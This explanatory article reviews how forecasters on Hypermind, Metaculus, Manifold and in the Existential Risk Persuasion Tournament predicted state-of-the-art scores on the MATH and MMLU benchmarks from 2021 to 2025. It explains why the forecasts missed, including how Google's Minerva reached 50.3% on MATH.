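# Forecasts of AI benchmark scores on Hypermind, Metaculus and Manifold, 2021 to 2025

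## The 2021 Hypermind contest and what its forecasters expected

AI researchers track progress largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score AI systems, usually by percentage correct. The state of the art is the best score reported for any eligible system by a given date. Benchmark scores are convenient to forecast because the test stays the same from year to year and the result is a single number. Someone who guessed in 2021 what the best score would be in 2025 could later measure how far off they were.

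Since 2021, forecasters have predicted AI benchmark scores on three public platforms, Hypermind, Metaculus and Manifold. Their record can be used to check the common claim that forecasters always underestimate AI. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reviewed the early misses and predicted that many experts would soon be surprised again. The best-known miss comes from a 2021 contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, organised through Hypermind. Its forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to be 12.7% by the end of June 2022. The actual best score was 50.3%.

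### MATH and MMLU

Steinhardt's contest covered four benchmarks, but most of the later forecasting concerned two of them, MATH and MMLU. He was a co-author of both.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 5,000 of which are reserved for the test. The problems cover seven subjects at five levels of difficulty. One of the easier problems is to find how many different groups of two marbles a boy can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. The answer is 7, because there is one group of two yellows and there are six ways to pick two different colours out of four. The AI system has to produce each answer itself, with no options to choose from, and a program checks it against the correct answer.

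The language models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. For comparison, they gave 20 of the test problems to six university students, who had an hour and had to calculate by hand. One student, who disliked mathematics, got 8 right (40%). The others got 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. One of the two who got 18 (90%) was a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose only mistakes were arithmetic slips. Hendrycks and colleagues called the comparison "rough", and the sample is too small to support a precise one.

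MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) depends more on knowledge. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had students collect 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. A high-school mathematics question asks how many daps equal 42 baps if 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. The choices are 28, 21, 40 and 30, and the answer is 40, because 42 baps equal 70 yaps. A law question asks whether an encyclopedia salesman can recover damages after he ignores a warning sign, drives up to a house and sets off an explosive charge in the driveway.

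Guessing among the four options earns 25%. People without special training, hired through the online job marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, scored 34.5%. The paper's estimate for experts is 89.8%, based on the scores of exam-takers at the 95th percentile where those were available and on educated guesses where they were not. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% after seeing a few example questions, and UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9%.

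### How the platforms collect and score forecasts

Forecasting questions about benchmark scores usually require a probability distribution over the possible scores, because a single number leaves out how sure the forecaster is. The median of the distribution is the score that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall below. A 90% credible interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the outcome. Forecasters are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 90% of outcomes fall inside their 90% intervals.

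When the question resolves, meaning it is officially settled under rules written in advance, the platform compares each distribution with the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. One such rule is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. If someone believes an event has probability *p* and reports *q*, their expected score is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* = *p*. For example, a forecaster who believes 70% has an expected score of −0.61 if they report 70% and −0.76 if they report 90%.

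The same rule heavily penalizes forecasts that are too narrow. Here are two invented forecasts of a benchmark score. Both put most of their probability below 20%, but one does so with much more confidence.

| Outcome | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast | Narrow forecaster's score | Wide forecaster's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 98% | 80% | −0.02 | −0.22 |
| 20% to 40% | 1.9% | 15% | −3.96 | −1.90 |
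| Above 40% | 0.1% | 5% | −6.91 | −3.00 |

The narrow forecaster scores 0.20 higher than the other if the outcome is below 20%, but 3.91 lower if it is above 40%. That loss would cancel the gains from about nineteen correct forecasts. Both forecasters were wrong in the second case, and could even have had the same median, but only the narrow one had treated the result as nearly impossible.

Hypermind runs standing prediction markets and separate contests. Trading in the markets is free and uses play money. Everyone starts with the same amount and gets no refill, and the best traders share yearly prizes of a few thousand euros, according to Hypermind (2026). For quantities such as test scores, Hypermind's *Usage & Benefits* describes a "continuous" question type, in which forecasters enter a distribution over a range. Steinhardt's contest used such distributions and paid cash from a fixed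 pool.

When the prize pool is fixed, one entrant's gain is another's loss, so entrants have little reason to explain their thinking to each other. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a worse version of this problem, in which the reward rule lets forecasters profit by convincing their rivals of something false.

Metaculus awards points to forecasters and publishes a community prediction, which combines all the forecasts on a question and gives recent ones more weight. For *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), a question about a later mathematics benchmark, the community median was at one stage 65.7%, with half of the probability between 52% and 78.5%. Only 15 people had answered by then. Metaculus and Hypermind sometimes ran the same questions. For a tournament that began in December 2020, Metaculus barred participants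 from answering the shared questions on Hypermind.

Manifold is a prediction market that uses a play currency called mana. On a yes-or-no question, traders buy shares in "yes" or "no", and the price serves as the probability. The market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was at 45% at one point. A price like this carries less information than a probability distribution over possible scores. If the question is whether a score will pass 80%, the price gives the chance that it will but doesn't show whether traders expect 81% or 99%.

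### The contest and its rules

Hypermind had hosted a larger AI contest between February and April 2021, with 26 questions and funding from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, according to ActuIA's *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023*. Steinhardt's contest had six questions. Forecasters answered each one for 30 June of every year from 2022 to 2025. They could enter from August to the end of September 2021.

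Two of the questions were about the computing power that different countries and organisations would use for AI. The other four were about the state of the art on MATH, MMLU and two computer vision benchmarks. In CIFAR-10, a system sorts small photographs into ten categories. The contest used the adversarially robust version, in which an attacker first makes slight changes to the pixels to cause mistakes. In Something Something v2, a system has to recognise the action in short video clips.

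The contest offered $5,000 in prizes per question, or $30,000 in all. Most of the money was for the later dates, with $3,000 of the total for the 2022 forecasts and $12,000 for the 2025 forecasts. About 60 to 70 people took part, so the average entrant stood to win about $80 per benchmark over the four years. Planned Obsolescence calls them superforecasters, meaning generalist forecasters with a strong measured record, usually on geopolitical questions. Some entrants may fit that description, but the contest was open to anyone.

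*Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) reproduced the rules for what counted as a score. For MATH, developers could train a system in any way that did not use the test problems, and the system could write out its working before it answered. They did not have to release the system publicly, but they had to report the score by 30 June, either in a published paper (a preprint was enough) or through an official channel such as a company's research blog. Steinhardt would decide unclear cases himself. The MMLU rule was stricter about training, since it excluded any system trained specifically on MMLU data, and it used a public leaderboard to settle doubtful cases.

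Under these rules, an unpublished result would not count, so forecasters had to consider whether developers would publish as well as how capable their systems would be. The starting score on MMLU also depends on the rules. The leaderboard, as Steinhardt copied it in 2022, lists 43.9% for GPT-3 given a few examples, 48.9% for UnifiedQA and 53.9% for a fine-tuned GPT-3 (one given extra training). Whether the fine-tuned GPT-3 qualifies depends on the data used in that training.

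The MATH rules also did not mention calculators or computer code. In the comments under Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), one reader asked whether a system that ran its own code could count. Another, who had helped to collect the human scores for MATH, said it could not. A short script can try a thousand candidate answers to a competition problem, and the test then no longer measures problem-solving.

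### The forecasts, and why they looked fast

The state of the art on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The crowd's central forecasts were 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. The expected gains grew from about 6 points by the first date to 21 points in the last year, though each forecast after the first was about 1.5 to 1.7 times the previous one. The crowd's distribution for MATH was narrow, and on Planned Obsolescence's reading, the forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20% in the first year. For June 2022 the crowd also expected 57.1% on MMLU, 70.4% on robust CIFAR-10 and 73.0% on Something Something v2.

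Steinhardt described his reaction that August in a post called "Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting", which *Forecasting Newsletter September 2021* (2021) linked to. The high MATH forecasts surprised him. He had expected the benchmark to stay hard for the near future, but the crowd predicted that the best system would score above 50% within four years. He wrote that he would be impressed by a system that got more than half of the problems right, and far more impressed by one that got 80%. If the crowd's trend continued, scores would reach 80% by about 2028. He found this hard to believe and was curious how the forecasters had arrived at it. Even so, he said that the forecasts had led him to expect more progress over the next four years than he had before.

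His surprise had a basis in the MATH paper. On most language tests of the time, bigger models did reliably better, and researchers could expect to solve a test by building a big enough model. On MATH, size helped little. The smallest version of GPT-2, with 0.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 5.4%, and a version with 15 times as many scored 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that accuracy would keep rising linearly with the logarithm of model size, and calculated that a model would need around 10<sup>35</sup> parameters to reach 40%.

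A rough version of that calculation starts with the 1.5 points added by a 15-fold increase in size, or about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, the 33 points between 6.9% and 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases. Starting from 1.5 billion parameters, that gives roughly 10<sup>35</sup>. The full-size GPT-3 had 175 billion, fewer by a factor of more than 10<sup>23</sup>, and scored only 5.2% on MATH when given eight solved examples first. The paper called the required size impractical and said that large gains would need new algorithms.

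The paper extrapolated over 26 orders of magnitude from only two points, which is weak support, and offered the result only on the assumption that the trend held. But the most obvious new method had failed too. When the researchers had their best model write out a solution step by step before answering, its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that early mistakes snowballed through the rest of the solution, but thought written working might help once models made fewer such mistakes. The contest rules allowed it.

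The crowd's forecast crossed 40% between June 2024 and June 2025. On the MATH paper's trend, no plausible growth in model size could reach that score, so the crowd was already assuming a source of progress that the paper had not found. Others in the field were more doubtful. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was too far beyond what AI systems could do, and Steinhardt had worried about that himself.

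Eli Lifland, a forecaster who entered the contest and published his predictions, also expected slower progress than the crowd did on both MATH and MMLU. He described MATH as extremely challenging and thought Steinhardt was giving the crowd too much credit, because anyone could join it.

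## The 2022 results and why the forecasts missed

Steinhardt compared the crowd's forecasts with the best published scores for 30 June 2022 and found that scores on MATH and MMLU had both risen much further than expected. Both results fell outside the crowd's 90% credible intervals.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference (points) | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
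| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| Robust CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

If the crowd had been calibrated and the four results independent, two or more would have landed outside the intervals only about 5% of the time. The results weren't entirely independent, because language models set the record on both MATH and MMLU, and a good year for language models would lift both scores. But both misses were large, with the results in the far tails of the crowd's distributions.

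Robust CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark to come in below forecast, by 3.8 points. This worried Steinhardt, who took it as a sign that AI systems were gaining abilities quickly and safety properties slowly. But one shortfall, still inside the forecast interval, is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

The MATH record rose in one step and the MMLU record in two. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* lists the dates of the MMLU steps. In December 2021 Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters from the AI company DeepMind, scored 60.0%. This was already above the crowd's forecast for June 2022, only ten weeks after the contest had closed. In March 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla reached 67.5% with a quarter as many parameters, thanks to better training.

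### How Minerva reached 50.3%

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google built it and what most of the steps added.

They started from PaLM, a general-purpose Google model with 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH, less than two points above the best model in the MATH paper, despite being hundreds of times larger. Up to this point, the results fit well with the MATH paper's pessimism about how much larger models would improve scores.

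Next, Google's researchers trained PaLM further on mathematical text from web pages and from papers on the preprint server arXiv. The 540-billion-parameter model trained on 26 billion of the 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) they had collected. Programs that clean web text for training often strip out mathematical formatting, which can turn an exponent into an ordinary digit, but the researchers kept the formulas intact. With one attempt per problem, the model now scored 33.6%, a gain of almost 25 points and the largest they reported.

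Minerva also wrote out its working. Each prompt began with four problems and their full solutions, and the model continued in the same style. In one MATH problem, a line parallel to *y* = 4*x* + 6 passes through (5, 10), and the task is to find where it crosses the *y*-axis. A mid-sized version of Minerva took the slope of 4, wrote *y* − 10 = 4(*x* − 5), simplified this to *y* = 4*x* − 10 and set *x* to zero to get −10. The dataset's own solution uses a different method. Minerva's MATH scores all include written working, so they don't measure how much the working helped. On GSM8k, a set of easier word problems, written working had raised PaLM's score by about 40 points, and on other tasks by roughly 5 to 25, according to *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*.

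The last step was a majority vote. The model produced 64 solutions to each problem, with some randomness so they differed, and the most common final answer became its answer. This raised the score from 33.6% to 50.3%. Voting works because a problem usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so the wrong votes are split. If a model gets a problem right in 20 of 64 attempts and no wrong answer appears more than 8 times, the vote picks the right answer, even though a single attempt has only a 31% chance of being right. The method fails when the model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one.

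Lewkowycz and colleagues repeated the tests with smaller versions of the model:

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Even the smallest Minerva, with a single attempt, beat both the crowd's forecast of 12.7% and the full-size PaLM, which had over 60 times as many parameters. The forecast would have been too low even if Google had never trained the largest Minerva. With majority voting, the 62-billion-parameter model passed 40%, a score the MATH paper had calculated would require about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters.

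Leaked test problems could have produced the same jump without any real progress, so Lewkowycz and colleagues looked for signs of this. They took the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved with the most agreement between attempts, searched for them in the mathematical web pages in the training data, and found none. They also changed the wording or numbers in 20 solved problems, and the model did about as well on the new versions. In a hand check of the same model's answers to 100 questions, about 8% of the correct answers had faulty or incomplete working, and about 30% did at the hardest level. If the 8% also applied to the full-size model with voting, that model would have solved about 46% of the problems with sound working, which is still far above the forecast.

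### The effect of a single day

Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced Minerva on Google's research blog on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted for the contest. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. Until then, the best published score was the 6.9% from the MATH paper. If the question had closed on 29 June, the crowd's forecast would have been 5.8 points too high instead of 37.6 points too low.

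Drori and colleagues had also tested AI systems on MATH problems in a 2021 paper. They used only 90 problems and changed the format of the questions, so Lewkowycz and colleagues did not treat the results as comparable.

However, existing systems could do better than the 6.9% record. When Lewkowycz and colleagues ran davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public model, on the full test, it scored 19.1%. If someone had published that result before the deadline, the crowd's forecast would have been too low even without Minerva, but only by 6.4 points.

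Minerva's release date greatly affected the size of the June 2022 error, but the crowd still underestimated how fast MATH scores would rise. If Google had released Minerva a day later, its score of 50.3% would have counted towards June 2023, for which the crowd had forecast 21%. The crowd had not expected a score that high until about the middle of 2025.

The timing also shows why a benchmark record is hard to forecast. It can stay unchanged for over a year and then jump when one laboratory publishes. In 2021, a sensible forecast for June 2022 might have put a lot of probability on little or no change and spread the rest over much higher scores. The median of 12.7%, with a narrow range around it, allowed for neither an unchanged record nor a large jump.

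### Prizes, software or the wrong people

Steinhardt considered several ways the contest itself might have been at fault, including low prizes. The prizes averaged about $20 per person for each benchmark and date. Since only a tenth of the money went to the 2022 forecasts, the average for June 2022 was nearer $8, which would not pay for much research.

Another explanation was Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions. Lifland complained about this in 2021, before anyone knew the results. He wanted all his forecasts to be substantially wider and told readers to pay attention mostly to his medians. A participant commenting under *AI Forecasting Two Years In* also remembered the limits as a severe constraint, and suspected that showing the current score on the page had lowered less informed forecasters' estimates.

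The software may account for part of the MMLU miss but little of the MATH one. Lifland reviewed his own forecasts after the results came in. His notes on MMLU included the question "Why is the max SD so low???" (SD is the standard deviation, a measure of width). He gave a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the result if the software had let him make it wider, and he thought the same might be true of the crowd. On MATH, where he called his forecast "quite poor", he had not reached the limit on width. He would have given more weight to high scores if he could have combined several curves, as Metaculus allows, but he was 90% sure that the result, 50.3%, would still have been above his 95th percentile.

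Nor was Lifland an unusually weak entrant. He came 70th of 146 in the contest's 2022 ranking, slightly better than average, despite missing badly on two questions. (That ranking covers more people than the 60 to 70 Steinhardt counted.)

The best test of all these explanations is a forecast that Steinhardt bought separately. He paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. Its members worked at a high hourly rate and used a tool that accepted any distribution. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be higher than 50.3%, the score Minerva reached in 2022. Steinhardt presumed that 50.3% would have been much further out in the tail of a Samotsvety forecast for 2022, which seems safe because the best score can't fall over time.

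Samotsvety's median for 2026 was also below the 52% that the Hypermind crowd expected by June 2025. Samotsvety's forecasters were better paid and more carefully chosen, and their software was less restrictive, but they still forecast a lower score. This is only one forecast, and it isn't fully independent of Lifland's, since he was a member of Samotsvety.

Superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) did no better. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reports that in the first stage, which centred on July 2022, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. They had not foreseen Minerva either, though some may have run out of time to update their forecasts. The tournament's AI experts gave higher forecasts, but perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva before they answered.

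Steinhardt later said that his Hypermind forecasters did not seem especially good at AI questions, or had not tried hard enough. He still thought the progress was surprising, because the AI-focused forecasters he had hired as a check were surprised too. That seems right for MATH, but the case is weaker for MMLU, given the limits on width that Lifland described.

### Whether AI researchers would have done worse

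Steinhardt also argued that the typical machine learning researcher would have missed by more than the crowd did. His main evidence was that the crowd's forecasts had looked too high to him in 2021, even though he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. Some of his students thought he expected much faster progress. He also cited the remark that MATH was a pointless dataset.

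Steinhardt acknowledged that no one had collected forecasts from researchers in advance, so his argument can't be checked against them. It depends on one person's reaction and his guess about where he stood among his peers. A year later, Steinhardt said the expert "forecasts" he had in mind were informal hallway conversations, and he was more optimistic about how well experts could forecast when they wrote down numbers and had a reason to get them right.

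Some later accounts present the 12% forecast for MATH as if it were a result. Marginal Revolution's *AI trends relative to AI predictions* (2024) attributes it to "researchers", but it came from the Hypermind contest, which anyone could enter.

### The case for a wider forecast

The forecasters could not have known how Minerva would work. PaLM came out in April 2022, and the papers that Lewkowycz and colleagues cite for prompting with worked solutions and for majority voting all appeared after the contest closed. In 2021 the published evidence on written working was discouraging, because writing out the steps had lowered the score in the MATH paper. The forecasters could still have allowed for the chance that some method would succeed.

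In reply to Steinhardt's results, the AI researcher Owain Evans argued that forecasters should have allowed for a much wider range of possible scores, because when the contest opened, researchers had tried only a few models and methods on MATH, and all of them scored very low. He would still have given a very low probability to scores above 95%, but more than 5% to a score of 80%.

He also suggested checking how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. His example was LAMBADA, in which models fill in the missing last word of a passage. The best score there rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year, close to the rise on MATH.

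However, LAMBADA and MATH scores started low for different reasons. *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016) explains that its creators kept only passages on which several simple language models had failed, so models of that kind would do badly "by design". Some of the early jump in LAMBADA scores may have come from moving to models that the filter had not targeted. MATH scores were low because the problems were hard for the models of the time. LAMBADA is also a single case, chosen after the MATH result was known.

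Lifland pointed to a similar case, SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which AI systems passed the human score in about a year and a half. Steinhardt's research group looked at the history of several benchmarks in July 2022 and often found an immediate large gain followed by slower progress. These examples are not a systematic count, and Lifland said he had not seen one.

Evans acknowledged that he was speaking in hindsight and had made no such forecast in 2021. But the LAMBADA scores were available then, and forecasters could have used them. Lifland listed among his own mistakes that he had given too little weight to how fast scores on new language benchmarks tend to rise. He had also underestimated how many easy improvements remained once GPT-3 had drawn more people into the field.

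## New forecasts for MATH and MMLU, and how they turned out, 2022 to 2025

Steinhardt responded to the 2022 results by publishing his own forecasts on 17 July 2022. He predicted the best MATH and MMLU scores in June 2023 and explained his reasoning. Metaculus had already opened questions on both benchmarks, with rules copied from the Hypermind contest, and Hypermind's forecasters were working on a second round.

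### Steinhardt's forecast for June 2023

Steinhardt and his research group spent about an hour on the forecast. They listed what might matter, looked up the relevant facts, wrote down their forecasts, then discussed and revised them. For MATH, they estimated the score in several ways.

One approach was to extend the past trend. The record had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% at the end of June 2022, which Steinhardt gave as 2.9 points a month. Another year at that rate would bring the score to 85%. His rate is slightly too high. The record rose 43.4 points in just under 16 months, or about 2.7 a month, which leads to 83%. A bigger weakness is that the whole rise came from Minerva, so the trend was a single jump averaged over 16 months.

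Steinhardt did not expect that pace to last, because his group had found slowdowns on other benchmarks. But he thought MATH still had plenty of easy improvements left, so he guessed that scores would rise at 60% of their earlier pace, which gave a forecast of 71%.

The group also listed technical changes that could raise the score. The most promising was a better way of choosing among a model's answers. When the 62-billion-parameter Minerva made 256 attempts at each problem, it produced a correct and soundly reasoned answer at least once on 68% or more of the problems, but majority voting got only 43.4% right. A perfect method of choosing could add about 25 points without improving the model, and Steinhardt could easily imagine a gain of 8. If a large organisation tried to improve on Minerva, he expected all the changes together to add 21 points, which again gave 71%. He put a 25% chance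 on a gain below 14 points and a 20% chance on one above 28.

Steinhardt also considered the chance that nobody would publish a better score. He counted six leading language-model papers since the start of 2019, or 1.7 a year. If such papers appear at random at a constant average rate, the chance of a year without one is *e*<sup>−1.7</sup>, or 18%. For work aimed specifically at mathematics, he guessed 1.1 papers a year, which makes the chance of none 33%. If the two were independent, the chance of a year with neither kind of paper would be 6%. He raised this to 12%, because a year with few papers of one kind would probably have few of the other, and because the developers of a new model might not test it on MATH or use all of Minerva's methods.

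Together these estimates gave a median of 71%. The Metaculus median was 74%, so Steinhardt raised his to 73%. He gave a 10% chance to scores below 55% and a 10% chance to scores above 90%. Unlike the Hypermind crowd's forecast for 2022, his forecast allowed for both a stalled record and another large jump.

For MMLU, the record was Chinchilla's 67.5%, but on the 19 of 57 subjects in science and mathematics, Chinchilla scored 54.9% and Minerva 75.0%. A model with the strengths of both would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points overall and reach 74.2%. Steinhardt gave a 65% chance that someone would train such a model within the year, yet he used 74.2% as his starting point. He then added a year of progress at three-quarters of the past rate, which gave 85%. The same calculation from the actual record gives 78%. His final median was 82%, after he allowed for other estimates and for the chance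 of no new model.

### The results for June 2023

The table compares the medians from July 2022 with the best scores a year later.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | about 83% |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Best score, June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt's forecast was 3.4 points too high on MATH and 4.4 too low on MMLU, and both results were well inside his range. He judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better. He had adjusted his MATH median towards the crowd's, so the two forecasts were not independent.

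Hypermind's MATH forecast was reasonable too. Its median was further from the result than Steinhardt's, but its distribution was narrower and still contained the result, so he thought Hypermind had forecast better than he had on that question. But on MMLU, the result was far outside Hypermind's distribution for the second year in a row.

The Hypermind forecasters had time to use Steinhardt's reasoning. They could revise their forecasts until 14 August, four weeks after he had published it and said that 72.5% looked too low. Combining the strengths of two existing models would have been enough to exceed 72.5%. By October, Google's Flan-PaLM had scored 75.2%.

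Metaculus had more flexible software. It also told forecasters, in the text of its question *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, that the 2022 result had fallen far outside Hypermind's intervals. One person who had entered the Hypermind contest thought its traders were less informed. Another reader of Steinhardt's review asked whether some of them had left their 2021 forecasts in place. Unchanged forecasts can't explain much on MATH, where Hypermind's median for June 2023 had risen from 21% to 64.1%, but they might have mattered more on MMLU.

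Two results are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and both came from the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 later, every forecaster's record for 2023 would look different. The entrant who criticised Hypermind's traders had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

### Which of Steinhardt's reasons held up

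In 2023 Steinhardt revisited his list of possible improvements on MATH and estimated how many percentage points each had contributed.

| Source of improvement | Expected gain, 2022 | Estimated gain, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A better method than majority voting | 8, possibly 25 | 0 |
| More mathematical training text | about 5 | −1 |
| A better-trained model | 4, if someone built it | 4 |
| Better written working | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
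| A larger model | about 2, if someone built it | 5 |
| More general training data | not on the list | 2 |

The estimated gains add up to 18 points, while the actual rise was 19.3. The estimates are guesses, because OpenAI had published little about how it trained GPT-4.

The largest estimated gain came from training the model on correct solutions written by GPT-4. OpenAI's researchers had GPT-4 solve training problems and kept the solutions that reached the right answer. They used these to teach the model to set out its working in a tidy format, not to improve its accuracy. Steinhardt suspected that the training also made the model better at mathematics, because a similar method had raised another model's score on the GSM8k word problems from 74% to 82%.

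Steinhardt thought his reasoning had been "good but not great", since most of the improvements he listed had happened. That seems a little generous, because the two changes he had ranked as the easiest added nothing to the score that counted. OpenAI did find a better method than majority voting, worth about 10 points, but the system had trained on data the rules did not allow. It also used only 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with Google's 26 billion. His total was close partly because other changes helped more than he had expected. Still, listing several possible improvements makes a forecast less dependent on any one of them.

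His reasoning on MMLU held up better. He had expected most of the progress to come from larger and better general-purpose models, and GPT-4 set the record after seeing five example questions, with no extra training for the test.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT had more forecasters in the same period. Between June and October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI and other fields made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Their MATH and MMLU questions were about 2024, a longer forecast horizon than Steinhardt's.

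The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. QuALITY is a reading test with long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

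An outcome with a 20% chance is not very surprising, so the experts' forecasts for the three benchmarks look only moderately low. The superforecasters gave the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts. All four outcomes depended on progress in language models, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated misses would be.

The Olympiad result was the least expected, though it was a smaller advance by the time it happened. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that AI systems could already solve easy and medium problems from elite school competitions. In May 2025, Google had announced that one of its models had solved a "medium-hard" problem from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad.

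The XPT forecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less in 2024 than it did, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, beat the individual forecasters on those 38 questions. Taking the median of many forecasts made them much more accurate, but did not clearly beat extending the trend. Most of the questions were not about AI, and according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Both rules would have predicted MATH scores poorly.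 Assuming no change would have missed Minerva's gain entirely, and extending the trend from June 2022 gave a forecast for 2023 about 14 points too high.

### Forecasts for 2024 and 2025

In July 2022 the Metaculus community also forecast scores for June 2024 and June 2025. Its median forecasts were 83% and 88% for MATH, and 88% and 93% for MMLU. Steinhardt noted that a score of 93% on MMLU would mean that a single model matched experts across a wide range of subjects.

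Metaculus lists an official result only for June 2023 in both *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* and *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*. Barnett (2021) separately asked, in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, what the record would be by 1 January 2025, and the answer was 94.8%. A record can't fall, so if the same scores qualify for both MATH questions, the forecast of 88% for June 2025 was at least 6.8 points too low.

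The forecast of 83% for June 2024 was probably too low as well. The last median that Metaculus lists for that date is 91.1%, with half the probability between 88.5% and 92.9%. Even a late median can be wrong, though. The last one for June 2023 was 76.3%, further from the result of 69.6% than the median of 74% from a year earlier. Some forecasters may have expected the higher GPT-4 score to count, even though it broke the rules on training data.

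On MMLU, the record in June 2023 was already 86.4%, only 1.6 points below the forecast for 2024. When the gap is this small, how a developer runs the test can matter. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, found that developers often ran MMLU in inconsistent ways, which made their scores hard to compare. Mai and Liang set up a leaderboard that used the same simple prompts for every model. The Metaculus rules, however, accept scores that companies report themselves.

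### Early and closing forecasts

The closing median on Barnett's question was 95%, almost exactly right. This shows little foresight, because OpenAI had released its o1 model in September 2024 with a score of about 95%. After that, forecasters mainly had to judge whether anyone would beat it by the end of the year.

Barnett's question opened in December 2021, before Minerva. The earlier Hypermind and Metaculus forecasts give an idea of what people expected for the same date. The first two figures in the table are halfway between the medians for June 2024 and June 2025.

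| Forecast made | Median for about January 2025 | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, August to September 2021 | about 42% | −53 |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | about 86% | −9 |
| Metaculus, at closing | 95% | +0.2 |

Most of the improvement came in the months around Minerva's release. Looking only at the closing forecast would make this seem a success and hide how wrong forecasters had been three years earlier. The MMLU question for June 2023 has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its last median was 86.6%, 0.2 points from the result, but GPT-4's score had been public since March.

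Reviewers can avoid this by choosing an earlier forecast. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) used the community prediction a quarter of the way between each question's opening and closing. But on Barnett's question, the quarter mark was in mid-September 2022, when Minerva was already widely known. Metaculus averages each forecaster's points over the life of a question, so those who wait until the answer is obvious earn fewer points.

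### The dispute over calculators and code

The MATH forecasts were also hard to judge because people disagreed about which systems counted. In August 2023 researchers tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code while working on a problem. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that it scored 69.7%, against 42.2% for GPT-4 without code. With better prompting, the version with code reached 84.3%. If that score counted, AI had passed the Metaculus forecast for June 2024 about ten months early.

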